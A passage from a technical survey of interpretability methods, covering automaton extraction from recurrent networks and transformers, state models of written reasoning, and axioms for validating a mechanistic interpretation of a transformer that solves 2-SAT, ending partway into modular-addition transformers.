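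If the RNN had classified the string differently from the L* automaton in the last step, the string would have gone back to L* as a counterexample, and L* would have produced a corrected automaton. In either case, the comparison then restarts. It ends when every region is paired with one state and every classification it checks is correct. The loop resembles CEGAR, but it tests two descriptions at once and uses the network to resolve each disagreement.

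To split a region, the algorithm trains a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves a wide margin between the vectors it separates. Each split after the first normally adds one region, however many dimensions the vectors have. Weiss and colleagues make the first split along up to ten dimensions at once, which gives up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, and they supply one accepted and one rejected string at the outset. They do both because, starting from one region, the comparison can easily accept an automaton that is too small, such as the one-state automaton above.

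The algorithm runs every counterexample through the RNN, so each one is genuine. Every state of the final automaton therefore reflects a difference between actual inputs, and a large automaton is evidence that the network's behaviour is complicated.

### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues tested their extraction method on networks trained on the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark whose automata have at most five states. It recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on random languages with automata of five or ten states. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, the method recovered the exact target automaton from 36 of them. Most of the other extractions ran out of time, some with automata of more than 100 states, and one returned a two-state automaton for a five-state language.

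Splitting every dimension into two halves, as Omlin and Giles had suggested, did much worse. This gave even the smallest networks at least 2⁵⁰ regions, and the extraction was still unfinished after 1,000 seconds, often with over 60,000 states.

The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. The following networks all classified their training strings perfectly, and the last three also scored 100% on 2,000 test strings.

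- **Balanced parentheses.** L* proposed automata that handled deeper and deeper nesting, until the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random sampling found no such string in the same 400 seconds, and its automaton handled only two levels of nesting, against eight.
- **Email addresses.** The network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes L* had proposed an automaton with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.
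- **The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between.** L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds. A further 85 seconds of comparison showed that the network accepted "aca11". The last automaton had 118 states.
- **Simple lists in the JSON data format.** The network accepted lists with no closing bracket. The last automaton had 441 states and agreed with the network on all sampled strings.

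The extracted automata are most readable when a network has learned its language properly. When it has not, the counterexamples are more useful than the automaton. For example, the JSON automaton is far too large to read, but a counterexample with one missing bracket shows that the network did not learn the intended rule.

### What an extracted state stands for

The concretisation of a region is the set of all vectors that the classifiers assign to it, though the network may never produce most of them. L* produces the final automaton. Several regions can be paired with one state of this automaton, and the state's concretisation is then the union of those regions.

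In the extended version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues describe the method as a combination of exact learning and abstract interpretation, but the abstract step is not sound because it follows only one vector from each region. The result is guaranteed to hold for the other vectors only if the network, given the same input, always maps vectors in the same region to a common region.

Suppose the network in the example correctly rejects "aa" and "aab" but wrongly accepts "aabb". If the vectors for "aa" and "aab" lie in the same region, that region contains states that behave differently, because adding a "b" leads to rejection from one and acceptance from the other. The comparison follows both symbols from "aa" but does not continue past "aab", which the network rejects, because it has already explored that region. L* never queried "aabb" either. The two automata therefore agree, and the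 method stops with an incorrect result. Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee agreement with the RNN.

Testing more strings reduces this risk but cannot remove it. If an automaton and a network agree on 1,000 random strings, an analyst can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of strings drawn in the same way. They could still disagree on many rare strings, such as those with deeply nested parentheses, which are very rare among random strings of letters and brackets.

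A finite test would be conclusive if the network were known to behave like an automaton of limited size. If two automata with m and n states differ, they differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. For two ten-state automata over three symbols, that means checking hundreds of millions of strings. RNNs have no such bound in general, because their vectors can take infinitely many values and some RNNs can count without limit, which no finite automaton can do.

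### Extraction from transformers

A transformer reads the whole string at once and passes no state vector from one symbol to the next, so Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained an RNN to imitate a transformer and then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the RNN. The RNN had to reproduce both the transformer's answers and the vector from which the transformer computed them. They concede that the resulting state transitions are a "simulation" of how the transformer works.

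They tested small BERT-style transformers, which classify a whole string, on 16 languages. The table covers five of these languages and gives the share of strings on which each pair agreed. About half the strings in each test belonged to the language.

| Language | Transformer and language | RNN and transformer | Automaton and transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 4 (no "000") | 100% | 100% | 100% |
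| Tomita 3 | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Binary multiples of 3 | 48% | 65% | 69% |
| Tomita 6 | 50% | 53% | 76% |
| Parity | 50% | 50% | 99.6% |

When the transformer had learned a language perfectly, the automaton matched it perfectly. For languages the transformer had not learned, the automata had around 30 states, although the languages themselves need fewer than ten. Zhang, Wei and Sun take the extra states as evidence that the transformers memorised sequences instead of learning the pattern.

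The middle column makes that reading doubtful. On parity, the automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of strings, but the RNN agreed with the transformer on only half. If these figures come from the same strings, the automaton disagreed with the RNN it was extracted from on about half of them, so its agreement with the transformer can't be the result of a faithful extraction. A small automaton could easily match a transformer that gave almost every string the same answer. The 30 states may also reflect the RNN rather than the transformer.

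When a transformer writes out its intermediate results, researchers can look directly for states inside it. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-like model to combine a sequence of elements from a group with 60 elements, such as the integers under addition modulo 60. The model writes the running result after each element, so the correct automaton has 60 states, one for each possible result.

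Each state can be reached from 60 pairs of a previous result and a new element. The team could match 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a state whose pairs activated them, compared with 79.6% and 38.7% in the two layers before it. Activations for the same state were similar across different inputs and distinct from those for other states, with nearly 100% accuracy on both measures. Here the model itself replaces the activation vector with one of 60 symbols at every step. Small differences between vectors for the same state are therefore unlikely to build up, provided the model relies on the last written result, as the team's activation-swapping experiments suggest.

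*Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) examined transformers trained on three formal languages. It found that on the two languages the models learned perfectly, a linear boundary could separate the activations for different automaton states. On the third, where the best accuracy was 98.3%, activations for different states were intermixed.

### A test with known hidden states

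Natural text has no known correct automaton to compare with an extracted state model, and even a convincing model could be an artefact of the grouping method. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests grouping on data whose hidden states are known. The results below come from a later revision, which replaced the design and main findings of the exploratory version from May 2026.

The data come from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between four hidden states and emits one of six visible symbols from each. There are three settings, which use the same probabilities of moving between states but differ in how much a symbol reveals about the state. If all four states are equally likely at the start, seeing the first symbol raises the probability of the state most likely to emit it to 83% in the easy setting but only 35% in the hard one.

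X trained 15 small two-layer transformers, five in each setting, to predict the next symbol until their loss was close to the theoretical minimum. It then used k-means to sort activations from one point in each network into four clusters, and labelled calibration data to match each cluster to a hidden state. With the clusters fixed, X counted the moves between them on new sequences and scored how far the frequencies were from the true probabilities using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

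| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained transformer, labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy setting, the clusters recover much of the true structure, but clusters from a transformer with random weights recover almost as much, so the score is not evidence that training produced the states. Training clearly helps only in the medium setting. In the hard setting, the clusters are no better than random labels. A second set of transition probabilities gave the same decline.

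Interventions gave similar results. X replaced an activation with the centre of a chosen cluster and compared the transformer's prediction with the symbol probabilities of the corresponding hidden state. In the easy setting, the right centre cut the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, and a wrong one raised it to 0.938. In the hard setting, the divergence was 0.0223 with the right centre and 0.0228 with a wrong one, so the choice of cluster hardly mattered. Clustering a sparse autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations did not help either, giving 0.117, 0.258 and 0.416 in the three settings.

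Four classes may be the wrong kind of description even though the process has four states. The transformer receives only symbols, and an ideal observer of those symbols would identify the current state correctly 56% of the time in the easy setting and 38% in the hard one. The observer tracks a probability for each state, and these probabilities vary continuously. In the hard setting they stay close together, so there may be no separate regions to find.

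X limits the claims to small transformers on synthetic data. K-means was also given the correct number of states, which an analyst of a language model would not know.

### State models of written reasoning

Several groups have nevertheless fitted state models to language models that reason in writing. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) turns each reasoning step into a vector, groups the vectors with k-means, and treats moves between clusters as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. People then read the steps in each cluster and summarise what they have in common.

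Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, define a state by how the activations change. They take the activation vector at the end of each sentence, compress it to a shorter vector z, and fit a small number of linear rules,

zₜ₊₁ = Aₛzₜ + bₛ + noise,

one for each state s, along with the probabilities of moving between states. Two sentences can share a state even if their vectors are far apart, as long as the same rule describes what happens next. A statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters chooses the number of states.

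They compared four base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further for reasoning. Each table cell gives the base model's value first. "Persistence" is the share of sentences followed by one in the same state, and "structure" measures how far the transition probabilities are from uniform. The last column is calculated from the two columns before "structure".

| Model | Effective number of states | Persistence | Structure | Persistence − 1/states |
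|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen/QwQ, 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

Harrasse and colleagues regard the rise in structure as the most consistent effect of reasoning training, but the last column suggests a simpler explanation. If staying in the same state is the only move with more than its uniform share of probability, structure equals persistence minus 1/n, where n is the number of states. This matches all eight reported values to within 0.02. The measure therefore shows that the reasoning models use more states or stay in them longer, but not that they follow more definite routes between states.

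The team also tested whether the abstract steps compose. In a Markov chain, applying the one-step probabilities twice gives the two-step probabilities. The low and high halves of the six-state counter fail this test. For the reasoning models, the mismatch was smaller than in sequences with shuffled labels. This is weak evidence, because a shuffled sequence has no memory and also passes the test, apart from sampling noise. A direct comparison is more informative, and in most runs a chain that depends on one previous state did better than one that depends on two.

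Shuffling the labels also made the rules predict worse, but some drop was expected because the fitting procedure had used the next vector to choose each label. In a stronger control, which put the sentences in random order, the state model predicted worse than a single linear rule, so its advantage depends on the order of the reasoning. In another experiment, the team shifted a base model's activations towards the transitions of its reasoning version, and the base model did better on hard problems that it had consistently failed. This supports the view that the fitted dynamics affect behaviour, although it does not show that the division into states is the reason.

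### Distance and behaviour

K-means groups vectors that are close together, while the method of Weiss and colleagues separates vectors that the network treats differently. These criteria often conflict. If a network accepts whenever some activation exceeds 0.5, the values 0.49 and 0.51 are close but lead to different answers, while 0.51 and 0.99 are far apart but lead to the same one. On the networks trained on parentheses, k-means with up to 100 clusters reached a nesting depth of only three, and even then its automata accepted some unbalanced strings. On the email network, the k-means automaton rejected every string.

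Distances also depend on how the information is encoded. In X's experiments, a linear readout of the last four symbols recovered the ideal observer's probabilities at least as well as a readout of the trained transformer's activations. But this information did not form clusters. K-means on the same four symbols gave transition scores of 1.032, 0.964 and 0.779 in the three settings, much worse than random labels. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) raises the related objection that clustering a language model's hidden states produces a graph that changes with the layer, the clustering algorithm and the way the text is divided into steps.

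Ideally, the states of a machine extracted from a network's behaviour would be causal states. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) defines two pasts as belonging to the same causal state if they lead to the same prediction of the future. Causal states give the smallest model that predicts optimally. L* approximates them with a finite list of endings, so it can miss a difference that shows only after an ending not on the list. For a language model, comparing next-token probabilities is not enough, since two pasts can give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses hidden Markov models chosen to have hidden dynamics richer than their next-token probabilities.

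Language models also return probabilities, which are almost never exactly equal for two different pasts. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapt L* by treating probabilities as equal if they differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Equality within a tolerance does not by itself define classes. With a tolerance of 0.1, 0.50 matches 0.58 and 0.58 matches 0.66, but 0.50 does not match 0.66, so an algorithm needs another rule to decide where 0.58 belongs. Rounding to one decimal place gives well-defined classes, but it separates 0.549 from 0.551.

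## A transformer that decides 2-SAT, checked step by step

A state machine can agree with a network on every tested string even if the network works differently. A mechanistic interpretation is a human-readable program that is supposed to match the network's intermediate results as well as its answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, observed that researchers had no agreed standard for judging such programs. They proposed axioms modelled on abstract interpretation and tested them on a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas are satisfiable. Their revised version, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), also applies the axioms to an earlier account of a network that does modular addition.

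### The four axioms

The analyst first splits the network t and the interpretation into n components each, the functions f₁, …, fₙ for the network and h₁, …, hₙ for the interpretation. For an input x, let sᵢ and aᵢ be the states of the network and the interpretation, respectively, after i components. For each i, the analyst also supplies an abstraction function αᵢ, which maps the network's activations to a state of the interpretation, and a concretisation function γᵢ, which maps a state of the interpretation back to one vector of activations. The interpretation starts from a₀ = α₀(x). Let Rᵢ be the rest of the network after component i.

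An interpretation is ε-accurate if the following conditions hold for every i, with x drawn at random from a chosen distribution of inputs.

- **Prefix equivalence:** Pr[αᵢ(sᵢ) = aᵢ] ≥ 1 − ε. After running separately for i steps, the network and the interpretation are in matching states.
- **Component equivalence:** Pr[αᵢ(sᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁))] ≥ 1 − ε. If the interpretation takes over the network's actual state before step i, its own step i leads to the matching state.
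- **Prefix replaceability:** Pr[t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(aᵢ))] ≥ 1 − ε. If the interpretation runs the first i steps, γᵢ converts the result to activations and the network finishes the computation, the output is the network's usual one.
- **Component replaceability:** Pr[t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁))))] ≥ 1 − ε. The output is also unchanged if the interpretation runs only step i.

Component equivalence is the commuting diagram from Jenner's agenda, α(f(s)) = F#(α(s)), except that it covers only states the network reaches on inputs from the distribution and allows a fraction ε of failures. The two replaceability axioms have no counterpart in that diagram, because they use γ.

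The strictness of the axioms depends on where the analyst cuts the network into components. With a single component, all four axioms require only that the outputs agree, so any correct program for the task would pass on a network that performs the task well. Each extra cut adds an intermediate state that has to match. The axioms don't test what happens inside a component.

Palumbo and colleagues summarise validity as invariance to interleaving, meaning that an analyst can swap network components for interpretation components without changing the result. With three components, seven of the eight possible combinations include at least one interpretation component. The replaceability axioms cover five of these seven, omitting the two in which the interpretation runs the last step and only one earlier step. Each added component doubles the number of combinations, while the number of checks under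 the four axioms grows linearly.

If a network computes the same thing in two parallel parts and the interpretation describes both wrongly, replacing one part at a time can hide the errors. The output may stay unchanged because the other part still supplies the right value. Palumbo and colleagues therefore sketch a stronger axiom for networks with parallel branches, in which any set of parts may be replaced together, but they have no efficient way to check it.

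The paper also states two further axioms informally, without testing them. They concern compilation, the translation of the interpretation into a network. The strong version requires a compiler that turns the interpretation into the original network, weights included. The weak version requires only that the compiler produce a network with the same architecture and number of parameters. Either one would rule out programs that the architecture could not run.

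None of the four tested axioms limits how much computation α and γ may perform. Suppose a network compares two positive numbers and reports whether x₀ < x₁. A rival interpretation computes their reciprocals and reports whether 1/x₀ > 1/x₁. The answers always agree, and if α and γ also take reciprocals, so do the intermediate states. Palumbo and colleagues note that limiting α and γ to linear maps would exclude the rival, since a straight line meets the curve 1/x in at most two points. Jenner had similarly concluded that α must be simple.

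### The task and the network

A literal is a variable or its negation, and a 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses that each join two literals with "or". The formula is true if every clause is true. For example,

(x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

is satisfiable, because it is true when x₀ is true and the other two variables are false. The four clauses (x₀ ∨ x₁), (x₀ ∨ ¬x₁), (¬x₀ ∨ x₁) and (¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₁) are unsatisfiable together, since each one rules out one of the four possible assignments.

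The formulas in the study have ten clauses and up to five variables, so each has at most 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for 2-SAT, but trying all the assignments is also feasible here.

The network is a transformer with two blocks that reads a formula as a string of 41 tokens. Each clause takes up four tokens (an opening bracket, two literals and a closing bracket), and a colon ends the string. The network then predicts the next token, which is "s" for satisfiable or "u" for unsatisfiable. In each block, attention heads give every position a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons then processes each position separately. The first block has one attention head and the second has four.

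Palumbo and colleagues trained the network on 1.2 million random formulas, half of them satisfiable, and it classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly. They generated another 200,000 formulas for the analysis and kept 80,000 of these to test the axioms.

### A parser followed by an evaluator

In the first block, the position that holds a clause's second literal attends mainly to the clause's two literals. In the second block, the colon attends mainly to those second-literal positions. This suggests that the first block stores each clause at the position of its second literal and the second block reads the clauses from there. The first part of the interpretation is therefore a parser that turns the tokens into a list of ten clauses. Palumbo and colleagues proposed this without analysing the first block's neurons, and relied on the axioms to check whether they had missed anything.

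Attention patterns did not explain the second block, so the analysis started from the output and worked backwards. The network's scores for "s" and "u" are almost exact negatives of each other, so a single number, the SAT score, determines the answer. Attention's direct contribution to this score is always negative and was smaller than 6 in magnitude on every test formula. Only the neurons can make the score positive. Of the 512 neurons, 35 have a non-negligible weight on the score, and one of those is barely active. The other 34 all have weights above 2.9, so they can only raise the score.

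Let φ[a] mean that formula φ is true under assignment a. Each assignment is written as five letters, so TFFFF makes x₀ true and the other variables false. A formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the 32 statements φ[a] is true. The activation of each of the 34 neurons depends strongly on which assignments satisfy the formula. The second part of the interpretation is therefore an evaluator, in which each neuron tests some of the assignments. The last part returns "satisfiable" if any neuron is on.

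Most neurons respond to several assignments, with overlap between neurons, and some assignments make a neuron less active. Palumbo and colleagues describe each neuron in two ways.

- A **disjunction** lists the assignments for which the neuron's average activation is above 0.5. The neuron should be on if any assignment in the list satisfies the formula.
- A **decision tree** with at most four leaves predicts from the values of φ[a] whether the activation is above 0.5. It can also represent assignments that turn the neuron off. The tree for neuron 29 predicts "on" if FTTFF satisfies the formula but neither FFFFT nor TTTTT does.

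One neuron can evaluate φ under an assignment a because φ is false exactly when both literals of some clause are false. Suppose an attention head weights the ten clauses equally, and a neuron receives −20 from each clause whose literals are both false and 0 from every other. The average is 0 if φ[a] is true and −2 or lower if it is false. Adding 1 and applying ReLU then gives 1 for true and 0 for false. Palumbo and colleagues give a more general construction, in which several heads let one neuron test several assignments. Their construction proves that the architecture can evaluate formulas this way, but the trained weights may do it differently.

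### α and γ at each stage

The interpretation has three components, so α and γ have to connect it with the network at the input and after each component.

| Stage | State of the interpretation | α | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | string of tokens | reads token numbers as tokens | not needed |
| After the first block | list of ten clauses | picks the clause whose representative vector is most similar | writes each clause's representative vector, and averages elsewhere |
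| At the second block's neurons | 34 true/false values | "true" if the activation is above 0.5 | writes 2 for "true" and 0 for "false", with an average for attention's direct contribution |
| Output | satisfiable or not | identity | identity |

The ten literals form 100 ordered clauses, each with its own representative vector. To compute each vector, Palumbo and colleagues ran the first block with attention restricted to the clause's two literals, then averaged the results over the ten positions a clause can occupy. α₁ compares vectors by cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions.

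Both γ functions discard everything the description leaves out. After the first block, γ₁ puts the same average vector at the colon for every formula, which erases any information from the clauses at that position. γ₂ sets to zero the 478 neurons that the interpretation leaves out.

### Test results

Each figure below is an upper bound on ε. Palumbo and colleagues counted failures on the test formulas and reported the top of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

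| Component | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.0000374 | 0.0000374 | 0.0418 | 0.0418 |
| Evaluator, decision trees | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Evaluator, disjunctions | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.00290 | 0.00290 |
| Output, after decision trees | 0.0128 | 0.00433 | 0.0128 | 0.00433 |
| Output, after disjunctions | 0.00290 | 0.00433 | 0.00290 | 0.00433 |

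The paired figures agree for the parser because its prefix and component are the same. They also agree for the evaluator because the parser made no mistakes that affected it.

The parser's bound of 0.0000374 corresponds to no failures in 80,000 formulas, provided that (x₀ ∨ x₁) and (x₁ ∨ x₀) count as the same clause. If order matters, the bound rises to 0.849. A formula fails if any of its ten clauses is reversed, so if reversals were independent, reversing about 17% of clauses would be enough to produce the higher bound. Ordered clauses refine unordered ones, and only the unordered description fits the network. That description is also sufficient for the task, since the order of two literals never affects whether a formula is satisfiable.

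Although the first block parsed the formulas perfectly, replacing its output with γ₁'s representative vectors for the same clauses changed the network's answer for about 4% of formulas. The original vectors must therefore carry something besides the clauses that affects the answer. It could be useful information, or interference from earlier clauses that the second block has learned to tolerate. The test cannot distinguish between these, since γ₁ removes both.

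Replacing more of the network changed fewer answers. With both the parser and the evaluator in place, decision trees changed the answer for about 1% of formulas and disjunctions for 0.3%. The interpretation now did the second block's evaluation, so the block no longer had to compute it from averaged vectors.

### Why the worse description gives better answers

Decision trees describe the neurons better than disjunctions do, with an error of 0.182 against 0.309. These errors look large partly because a description counts as correct only if all 34 values are right. If mistakes were independent across neurons, error rates per neuron of about 0.6% for decision trees and 1.1% for disjunctions would be enough to produce them. But disjunctions predict the network's final answer better, with an error of 0.00290 against 0.0128.

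The final OR of the 34 disjunctions is an exact 2-SAT solver, however badly a disjunction describes its own neuron, because together the disjunctions list all 32 assignments. If a formula is satisfiable, at least one disjunction is true, and if it is unsatisfiable, every φ[a] is false and so is every disjunction. A disjunction can wrongly predict that its neuron is on only when the formula is satisfiable, so that mistake cannot change the answer.

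An exact solver disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong. The network got 0.24% of its original test formulas wrong, which is consistent with the bound of 0.29% on the analysis formulas.

The decision trees lack this safeguard. Each tree imitates one neuron, and nothing in the fitting procedure ensures that every satisfiable formula makes at least one tree predict "on". If a formula's only satisfying assignment is TFTFF or TTTFT, no tree predicts "on", so the interpretation returns "unsatisfiable". The network, which is rarely wrong, usually returns "satisfiable" for these formulas.

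An analyst who compared only answers would prefer the disjunctions. The program built from them is closer to a correct 2-SAT solver than the network is, but it gets the state of the neurons wrong on up to 31% of formulas. Palumbo and colleagues argue for testing each component for this reason. Readability also affects the choice between the two descriptions, since a list of assignments is simpler than 34 trees. Larger trees would not have settled the choice, because they predicted the activations hardly any better than small ones.

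### The amplified activation

α₂ counts a neuron as on if its activation is above 0.5, but γ₂ writes 2 for every neuron that is on. Without this amplification, when γ₂ writes 0.5 instead, the bound on prefix replaceability rises from 0.0128 to 0.249 for decision trees and from 0.00290 to 0.135 for disjunctions.

Accuracy falls without amplification because neurons can add too little to the SAT score to offset what attention subtracts. A neuron with activation 0.5 and a weight of 2.9 adds 1.45 to the score, while attention can subtract almost 6. A neuron with activation 2 adds 5.8, which by itself outweighs the average subtraction that γ₂ uses. Lower activations can only reduce the score, so the additional errors are satisfiable formulas that the network classifies as unsatisfiable. Half of the test formulas are satisfiable, so without amplification the network misses about half of the satisfiable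 ones with decision trees and about a quarter with disjunctions. Disjunctions probably do better because they turn on more neurons for each formula.

The neurons' actual activations are often below 2. Neuron 10, for instance, averages about 1.5 on formulas that TFFFF satisfies. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that the network sometimes reaches a positive score by adding several moderate activations, which would also explain why its neurons overlap so much. The output component is thus a weighted sum with a cut-off, and γ₂ supplies activations for which that sum behaves like an OR.

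This limits what the replaceability figures can prove about the evaluator. The score is positive if even one amplified neuron is on and negative if none is, so the real output layer returns the OR of whatever 34 values γ₂ encodes. Replacing the network up to that point therefore gives the same answers as running the whole interpretation, and the table has identical figures for the two tests. Both tests effectively check only the final answer, so an exact solver would pass them whether or not the network's neurons evaluated assignments.

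Component equivalence at the output is better evidence for the OR, because it uses the network's own activations instead of the artificial, amplified ones that γ₂ writes. The network's answer differs from the OR of the 34 thresholded activations on at most 0.43% of formulas, so the OR summarizes the network's real states well on random formulas. Having γ₂ write each neuron's typical activation would be a stricter test of whether the true/false values keep enough information for the network to finish the computation.

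### How component errors add up

Component equivalence tests each step from the network's true state, so it does not detect how a mistake in one step of the interpretation affects the next, but prefix equivalence does. Palumbo and colleagues require both because errors that are small in every component can compound in the worst case.

To bound the worst case, suppose each component fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and consider an input on which none of the first n components fails.

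1. The interpretation starts from a₀ = α₀(x), which matches the network.
2. If aᵢ₋₁ = αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁), then aᵢ = hᵢ(aᵢ₋₁) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁)). Component i does not fail on this input, so the last expression equals αᵢ(sᵢ).
3. Repeating this step gives aₙ = αₙ(sₙ), so the prefix does not fail either.

The prefix can therefore fail only on inputs where at least one component fails. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which gives

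Pr[αₙ(sₙ) ≠ aₙ] ≤ nε.

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. If three components fail on disjoint sets of inputs, each with probability 1%, and no later component corrects the errors, the prefix fails on 3% of inputs. For 100 components with an error of 1% each, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5% over 100 components would require an error of at most 0.05% in each.

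A similar argument covers replaceability. If the interpretation is in the right state before component i, replacing the whole prefix up to i has the same effect as replacing component i alone. Prefix replaceability can therefore fail only if an earlier component fails the equivalence test or component i fails the replaceability test, so the bound is again iε. Component replaceability alone is not enough, because testing it never feeds an error from one step of the interpretation into the next.

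For the 2-SAT interpretation, the bound is far too pessimistic. With disjunctions, the component errors add up to

0.0000374 + 0.309 + 0.00433 ≈ 0.313,

but the error of the whole interpretation is at most 0.00290, about a hundred times smaller. With decision trees the sum is 0.186 and the measured error 0.0128. The OR absorbs nearly all mistakes about individual neurons. With disjunctions, the complete interpretation even agrees with the network more often than the OR does when it receives the network's true thresholded activations. Component errors thus put a ceiling on the overall error but don't predict it, and only the prefix tests measure it. A deeper network whose later steps depended on exact intermediate values might come much closer to the ceiling.

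### One vector in place of a set

Here γ(a) is a single vector, whereas in program analysis it is a set of states. In both intermediate stages α(γ(a)) = a, so the vector belongs to the class of states that a describes. For example, thresholding activations of 0 and 2 at 0.5 recovers the original true/false values. But γ(α(s)) usually differs from s, and the network is not guaranteed to treat the two alike.

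A replaceability test therefore examines one member of each class, and the amplified activation shows how much the choice matters. Activations just above 0.5 often lead to "unsatisfiable" and activations of 2 to "satisfiable", although both have the same description under α₂, so the 34 values alone do not determine the network's answer.

A set-valued γ would expose this immediately. Let γ(a) contain every vector in which the neurons marked "true" have activations above 0.5 and the others lie between 0 and 0.5. Suppose also that attention never subtracts more than 6, which holds on the test formulas but hasn't been proved for all formulas. A sound abstract step can then return "satisfiable" only if at least five neurons are on, because five add more than 5 × 1.45 = 7.25 to the score, while four guarantee only 5.8. With fewer on, it has to return ⊤, even when all 34 are off, since 34 activations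 just below 0.5 could make the score positive. This rule is much less informative than the simple OR, which is correct for almost all the states that the network reached in the tests.

An analyst who uses a single vector does not have to account for the many states in such a set that the network never reaches. But the network may never reach that vector either, and it probably never reaches γ₂'s mixture of zeros, twos and averages. Interchange interventions and Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* insert activations recorded on other inputs instead of building new ones.

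### Samples in place of proofs

The interpretation also lacks the guarantee of soundness, because every figure in the study comes from sampled formulas. If a failure had probability p, the chance of seeing none in 80,000 independent formulas would be (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 0.0000374, which gives the parser's bound. With 100 possible clauses in each of ten places, there are up to 10²⁰ formulas. If all were equally likely, the parser could misread more than 10¹⁵ of them and still be within the bound.

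Such a check has practical advantages over a soundness proof. It needs only runs of the network and the interpretation, with no labels, and it works for a description that is nearly always right. In a soundness proof, a single exception makes the description unsound and forces the analyst to weaken it, as with the OR. Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as a minimal set that is necessary but perhaps not always sufficient.

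The choice of distribution matters as much as the number of samples. The decision trees have an average error of 1.3%, but they miss every formula that only TFTFF or only TTTFT satisfies. On a test set of such formulas, the same interpretation would disagree with the network almost every time the network was right. An interval analysis would have shown a failure on a whole class of inputs as a bound too wide to prove the claim. The average error doesn't show this failure, so finding it requires working through the trees or deliberately sampling those formulas.

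## Two arithmetic transformers: agreement on samples and proof

The 2-SAT interpretation was easy to test because clauses and true/false values either match or don't. Many networks compute with continuous quantities that almost never match exactly, so an analyst has to decide how large a difference to accept. Palumbo and colleagues faced this problem when they applied their four axioms to a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Researchers have used an interpretation of another small transformer, which finds the largest of four numbers, to prove a bound on the model's accuracy instead of testing agreement on samples.

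### Addition as rotation

In addition modulo 113, sums wrap round at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one block and 512 ReLU neurons on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. It learned to add nearly all the others correctly, and the team worked out the following algorithm from its weights and activations.

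1. **Encoding.** The network turns each input a into five angles wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Nanda and colleagues call these values of k the key frequencies.
2. **Angle sums.** Attention and the neurons combine the two inputs by the identities cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
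3. **Readout.** For each candidate answer c, the last layers compute cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) and add the results for the five frequencies. The candidate with the highest total is the network's answer.

For the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. Here are some totals for a = 100 and b = 20, giving the five frequencies equal weight. (The trained network weights them somewhat differently.)

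| Candidate c | 7 | 8 | 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine for k = 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Total for all five | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone would barely separate 7 from 15, because they differ by 8 and 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of 113. The other frequencies rule 15 out. The highest score for a wrong answer is 2.59, for candidates 16 away from the correct one.

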